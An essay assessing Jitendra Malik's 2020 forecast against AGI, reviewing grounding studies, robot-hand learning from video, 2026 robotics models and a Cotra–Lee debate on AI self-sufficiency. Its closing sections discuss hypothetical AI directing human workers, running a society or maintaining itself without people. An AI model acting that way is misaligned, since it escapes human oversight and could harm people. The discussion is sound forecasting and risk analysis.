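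*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's knowledge of concepts with what models had learned from language, or from language and images. It found that learning from language worked better for some concepts than for others. Emotion, for example, seemed not to depend heavily on the senses, but models trained on language alone had a poor knowledge of sensation and movement. The study also suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts, which favours Stanford's side of the 2021 exchange.

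*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation that both sides could accept. Text already contains the products of human grounding, so a model can exploit grounding "without possessing it" where the training text has enough consistent, accurate and well-distributed examples. On that account, models should have gaps where people write little. People write a great deal about justice, for example, but very little about skills they use unconsciously, such as judging how hard to grip a wet glass.

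More recent evidence comes from *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), which gave 21 models two kinds of test that psychologists had used on people. In one, the models listed whatever came to mind for an abstract word such as "justice". The researchers sorted the responses into categories, including sensory and motor content, emotions and inner states, and word association. They then measured how closely the mix for each word matched the human mix, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. On 293 nouns, the best model scored 0.37, while two groups of people would score about 0.97 against each other. On another set of 236 abstract words, the corresponding scores were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

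In the other test, models directly rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, touch, movement and emotion. The best model scored 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can largely recover these dimensions when asked about them, but do not use them as people do when describing a concept freely.

Malik could cite the first result, but it only partly fits his argument. The models relied more on word association than people did and mentioned fewer emotions and inner states. They used roughly as much sensory and motor content overall as people did, but often attached it to different words. The study had no model with a body for comparison, so the gap may have another cause, such as the way companies train chatbots to answer. And a model can reason well about justice without free-associating like a person.

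Language models have become much better at ordinary questions, which counts further against Malik. In 2020 Marcus and Davis gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and the model continued, "drink it. You are now dead." By November 2026 the best models were answering nearly all the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, having acquired a great deal of common sense without anything like a childhood.

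The case for grounding is much better for physical tasks. In a podcast from Stanford Engineering, the roboticist Jeannette Bohg says that robots can use the common sense in language models to reason and plan, but still lack the fine control needed to turn a doorknob. Bohg thinks new models could soon do for robotic control what language models did for language. If that happens, robots will have gained common sense from text before they gained motor skills, the reverse of the order Malik recommends.

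## What Malik has said since 2025, and how the forecast stands

On 26 March 2025 Malik gave a lecture in Hong Kong called "When Will We Have Intelligent Robots?" According to HKU Engineering, he discussed three skills that a useful robot needs: walking, finding its way around, and handling objects (manipulation). He showed humanoid robots crossing difficult ground and a system that helps a robot find objects in unfamiliar surroundings. HKU Engineering's account doesn't include an answer to the question in the title, although Malik may have given one in the lecture.

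Malik did become more specific about the obstacles. In *Robot Learning, with inspiration from child development* (October 2024), he had given the three skills roughly equal weight. He wrote that robots lacked data on the scale available for language and vision, and that learning by watching people "would go a long way to solving the big data problem".

He later gave an updated version of the talk, *Robot Learning, With Inspiration From Child Development*, at Carnegie Mellon University. The announcement gives no year, but its date of Friday 13 February fits 2026. By then he thought the biggest challenges were in manipulation, especially with multi-fingered hands. He still considered visual imitation essential but "not sufficient", because a robot also has to account for contact forces that a video doesn't show, such as how hard someone grips a jar to open it.

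The two abstracts and the account of the Hong Kong lecture do not mention AGI, superintelligence or a year, so Malik's answer of "no" in 2020 remains his latest known forecast.

Malik had a part-time research post at Meta in October 2024 and was running its robotics research by March 2025. He then moved to Amazon, where the Carnegie Mellon announcement lists him as a vice-president and distinguished scientist. Both companies would benefit if capable robots arrived soon, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for his caution. It might help explain his focus on manipulation, since warehouse work involves picking up many objects.

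### Learning to use a hand from ordinary video

A project from Malik's group at Berkeley shows how he hopes to get around the shortage of data. *Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026), with Malik as last author, describes a way to turn ordinary video of people using their hands into movements for a robot hand. The usual alternatives are slow because an operator has to steer the robot by remote control, or a programmer has to build a simulated world for each task and define what counts as success.

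The method works as follows:

1. One program tracks the person's hand through the video. Another, SAM 3D, works out the three-dimensional shape of the object from a single frame.
2. The system keeps that shape fixed and estimates the object's position and orientation (its pose) in each later frame. SAM 3D starts from random noise and refines it in small steps. At each step, the system replaces the pose with (1 − α) × the model's own update + α × a reference value that leads towards the pose in the previous frame. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how fast the object seems to be turning. A higher α keeps the object from jumping about between frames.
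3. The system draws several candidate poses for each frame and favours those that agree with one another. It then puts the hand and object on the same scale.
4. A physics simulator tries many variations of the robot hand's movements and gradually narrows the search towards those that make the object move as it did in the video. This is necessary because a robot's fingers differ from a person's, and because the video contains no forces.

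Three additions make the search more robust. The simulator holds the object still at the start while the robot hand adjusts its grip. It applies small random pushes so that an unstable grip fails. It also penalises the hand for missing a pick-up or a put-down.

On 655 motions recovered from everyday video, the success rate in simulation rose from 25% with an earlier method to 71% with the one Paliwal and colleagues developed. Most of the gain came from adjusting the grip. On clean motion-capture recordings, the earlier method already succeeded 72% of the time, and the new one 81%. Messy video therefore caused a large part of the earlier method's failures, and the new method prevented many of them.

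However, their definition of success is lenient. A motion counts if the object's average error is below 10 centimetres and about 29 degrees, which may be good enough for dusting a shelf but not for pouring tea into a cup.

The team also ran ten of the motions, including whisking, pouring and hammering, on real robot hands, after manually aligning each motion with the robot's workspace. These selected motions show that the method can work outside a simulator, but not how often it would. The method produces movements for a particular task and object, so a robot would need further training on such data to whisk in an unfamiliar kitchen.

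Useful video is scarce. Paliwal and colleagues sampled 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection that other researchers had already selected for hands interacting with objects. Only 187 showed meaningful handling, and 83, about 4%, passed all the checks. The method also assumes rigid objects, leaves out the rest of the scene and does not reliably distinguish a hand touching an object from one passing in front of it. Malik described this last limit at Carnegie Mellon.

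The project also complicates his case against learning from text. Its robot gets its data from videos of people, much as language models learn from what people with bodies have written. Malik could answer that the simulated hand still has to act and deal with the consequences, which a language model trained only on text does not. But the hand gets that experience in a simulator, which his abstract describes as "a pre-trained world model". So even his approach does not require a machine to learn everything through a physical body.

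### What robots can do in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, in September 2026, and people soon found that it could control robots directly (Williams 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Earlier language models had mostly broken a job into steps, such as fetching a rag before wiping up a spill, and left the movements to other software. Astra can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to. It used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with an impressive result by the fifth attempt, and it also sliced cucumbers. It briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specially for robots.

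The cucumbers are relevant because, according to *Lessons from Jitendra Malik*, his 2023 Berkeley lecture listed ordinary kitchen tasks that a young person could do and robots could not.

But Astra stops for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. Williams quotes Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale: "Currently it's not very useful." A robot that has to catch a slipping glass can't wait several seconds. Astra is also too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model for when its internet connection fails.

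Specialised models are improving too. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reports a record success rate on the RoboLab-120 benchmark with a model less than half the size of the previous best open model. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) claims that the company's model can control two-armed robots it has never encountered, on new tasks and in new places. Both are the developers' own announcements. A model can lead a ranking and still fail often, so a record is weak evidence that a robot will work in an unfamiliar home.

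People who build robots still describe unfamiliar conditions as the main difficulty. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that the biggest bottleneck was weak generalisation to situations outside the training data, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models* that even jobs in which the robot and its workspace stay the same remain expensive to automate if packages arrive at odd angles or cables bend differently each time.

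A robot that a company announces may not stay in use for long. In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, a warehouse system that coordinated several robotic arms. By 25 February 2026 Amazon had stopped using it, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025), though the company said the underlying technology would continue to support its staff. The update gives no reason, so the problem may have been cost rather than the robots' ability.

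Robot builders disagree more about how to fix the shortage of data than about whether it exists. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) released *EgoDex*, which they called the largest dataset of skilled human manipulation. It held 829 hours of video with tracked hand movements, about as many hours as a child who is awake for 12 hours a day lives through in ten weeks. Pathak, of the robotics company Skild, expects working robots to generate the data that improves them (Fortune (2026)), but robots have to be useful before people will buy enough of them. Dream Labs notes that self-driving cars avoided this problem because people were already driving cars and could record data as they went. Even with that advantage, progress on self-driving was slow.

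The roboticist Kyle Vedder is more optimistic. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he expects robots to follow the path of language models, with large-scale training on demonstrations followed by trial and error in simulation. Malik also relies heavily on trial and error in simulation. If Vedder is right, money can solve the shortage of robot data, and progress in manipulation could speed up as suddenly as progress in language did.

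### Progress in mathematics and AI research

AI has advanced much further in mathematics. As early as July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each solved five of the six problems. Most adults can wash a wine glass but could not solve any of these problems.

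The evidence on AI research is less clear. The work involves a lot of programming, and leading models can now finish long software tasks, but when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. AI may therefore be better at carrying out research than at finding the new learning techniques Malik thought necessary, though one trial is weak evidence.

### How the 2020 forecast has fared so far

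Machines learned to prove theorems before they could reliably clear a table, which fits Moravec's paradox well. Malik had warned in 2020 that vision and action are harder than they feel.

Malik's record on particular problems is mixed. Progress was fastest in language and high-level cognition, where he had expected unknown unknowns, and many of those obstacles were smaller than he feared.

Computer vision has partly developed as he expected. In 2020 he wanted a program that could guess the shape of a new chair from one view, and he treated this as a known problem that researchers could work through. At Carnegie Mellon he said that the core technology for reconstructing bodies, hands and objects "now exists", and he cited SAM 3D, which he had helped to develop. In less than six years, he had gone from describing an open problem to describing a tool that researchers could use. This supports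 his view that researchers knew what vision still needed, but it gives little support to his twenty-year forecast of "no".

Progress in one area can also speed up progress in another. In 2020 Malik discussed robotics, vision and language largely as separate problems with separate prospects. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training data, and Lorica describes attempts to automate the engineering work that each new robot application requires. If that works, estimates for manipulation that assume the pace of human researchers will be too long. The speedup would be limited because people still have to build robot hands, run them until they wear out and repair them.

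### Whether AGI needs hands

If AGI means matching people across most intellectual tasks, Malik's "no" looks likely to be wrong. Leading models still fall short of a good employee on some open-ended work, but more than 13 years remain before July 2040. If progress continues at anything like the recent pace, they will very likely close the gap by then.

Malik's forecast is much more likely to be right if AGI includes physical skill, and there is good reason to read it that way. In 2020 he proposed testing intelligence with a list of tasks that included navigation and handling objects. That list is the closest he came to a definition. He wrote it before ChatGPT existed, so he did not include physical tasks to make the test harder after language models succeeded.

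Fridman's question, though, was about intelligence, and many people would not count the ability to handle a saucepan as part of that. Paralysis does not make a person less intelligent. According to *Embodied intelligence in 2026*, *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, a January 2026 preprint from the University of Southern California, argues that an intelligent system must connect its symbols to things in the world but does not strictly need a body to do so. Under that definition, a system that learned from cameras and instruments could qualify without hands.

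Even on the physical definition, people who follow the field closely disagree about the date. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could maintain itself and keep growing without any human labour, which would require it to run its own mines, factories and power plants. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median is 50 years.

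Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether robots are limited mainly by their software or their hardware. Cotra leans towards software, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and controls force precisely, and to the cost of repairs, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week would be a poor replacement for a worker.

Their milestone is much harder to reach than the one in Malik's question. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working humanoid prototype and hundreds of millions of affordable robots, but a single prototype with human abilities could prove Malik wrong. Malik's "no" could therefore turn out to be wrong years before Lee's sceptical forecast did. If Cotra is right, Malik's "no" will almost certainly be wrong, whichever definition we use.

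### Dangerous AI without physical skill

The best argument against giving physical skill much weight is that an AI can get people to do physical work for it, by paying them, persuading them or giving orders through a company that already employs them. Cotra and Lee consider an extreme version, in which an AI runs a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee, the more sceptical of the two, thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people can. Cotra adds that a superintelligent system might skip humanoid robots by directing laboratory work on small biological or semi-biological machines. That is much more speculative, but the first argument does not depend on it.

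An AI may not need hands to do a great deal of damage or good. Much of science, finance and government already runs through computers, and software that speeds up AI research could change the pace of invention.

Malik does not appear to have answered this argument publicly, but he could reply that people can refuse orders, as Lee hopes they would. Lee also thinks an AI-run economy would need tens of millions of people, scattered across mines, forests and crawl spaces. If all the workers vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks restarting the world's chip factories could take decades. If he is right, those workers have knowledge that they gained by doing and never wrote down, which is close to what Malik says language models lack. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on such work because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar jobs by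 trial and error.

The reply gives a good reason to expect AI to depend on people for longer than its progress in mathematics might suggest. It is much weaker evidence that such AI would be safe, because a system can do serious harm while it still needs human help. This is a bigger problem for Malik's remarks about fear than for his forecast. His "no" may remain correct until 2040 if AGI must include manual dexterity. But he also dismissed fears of AGI within 10 or 20 years because he thought they depended on unrealistically fast progress, and progress has been very fast in the intellectual abilities that matter most to those fears.
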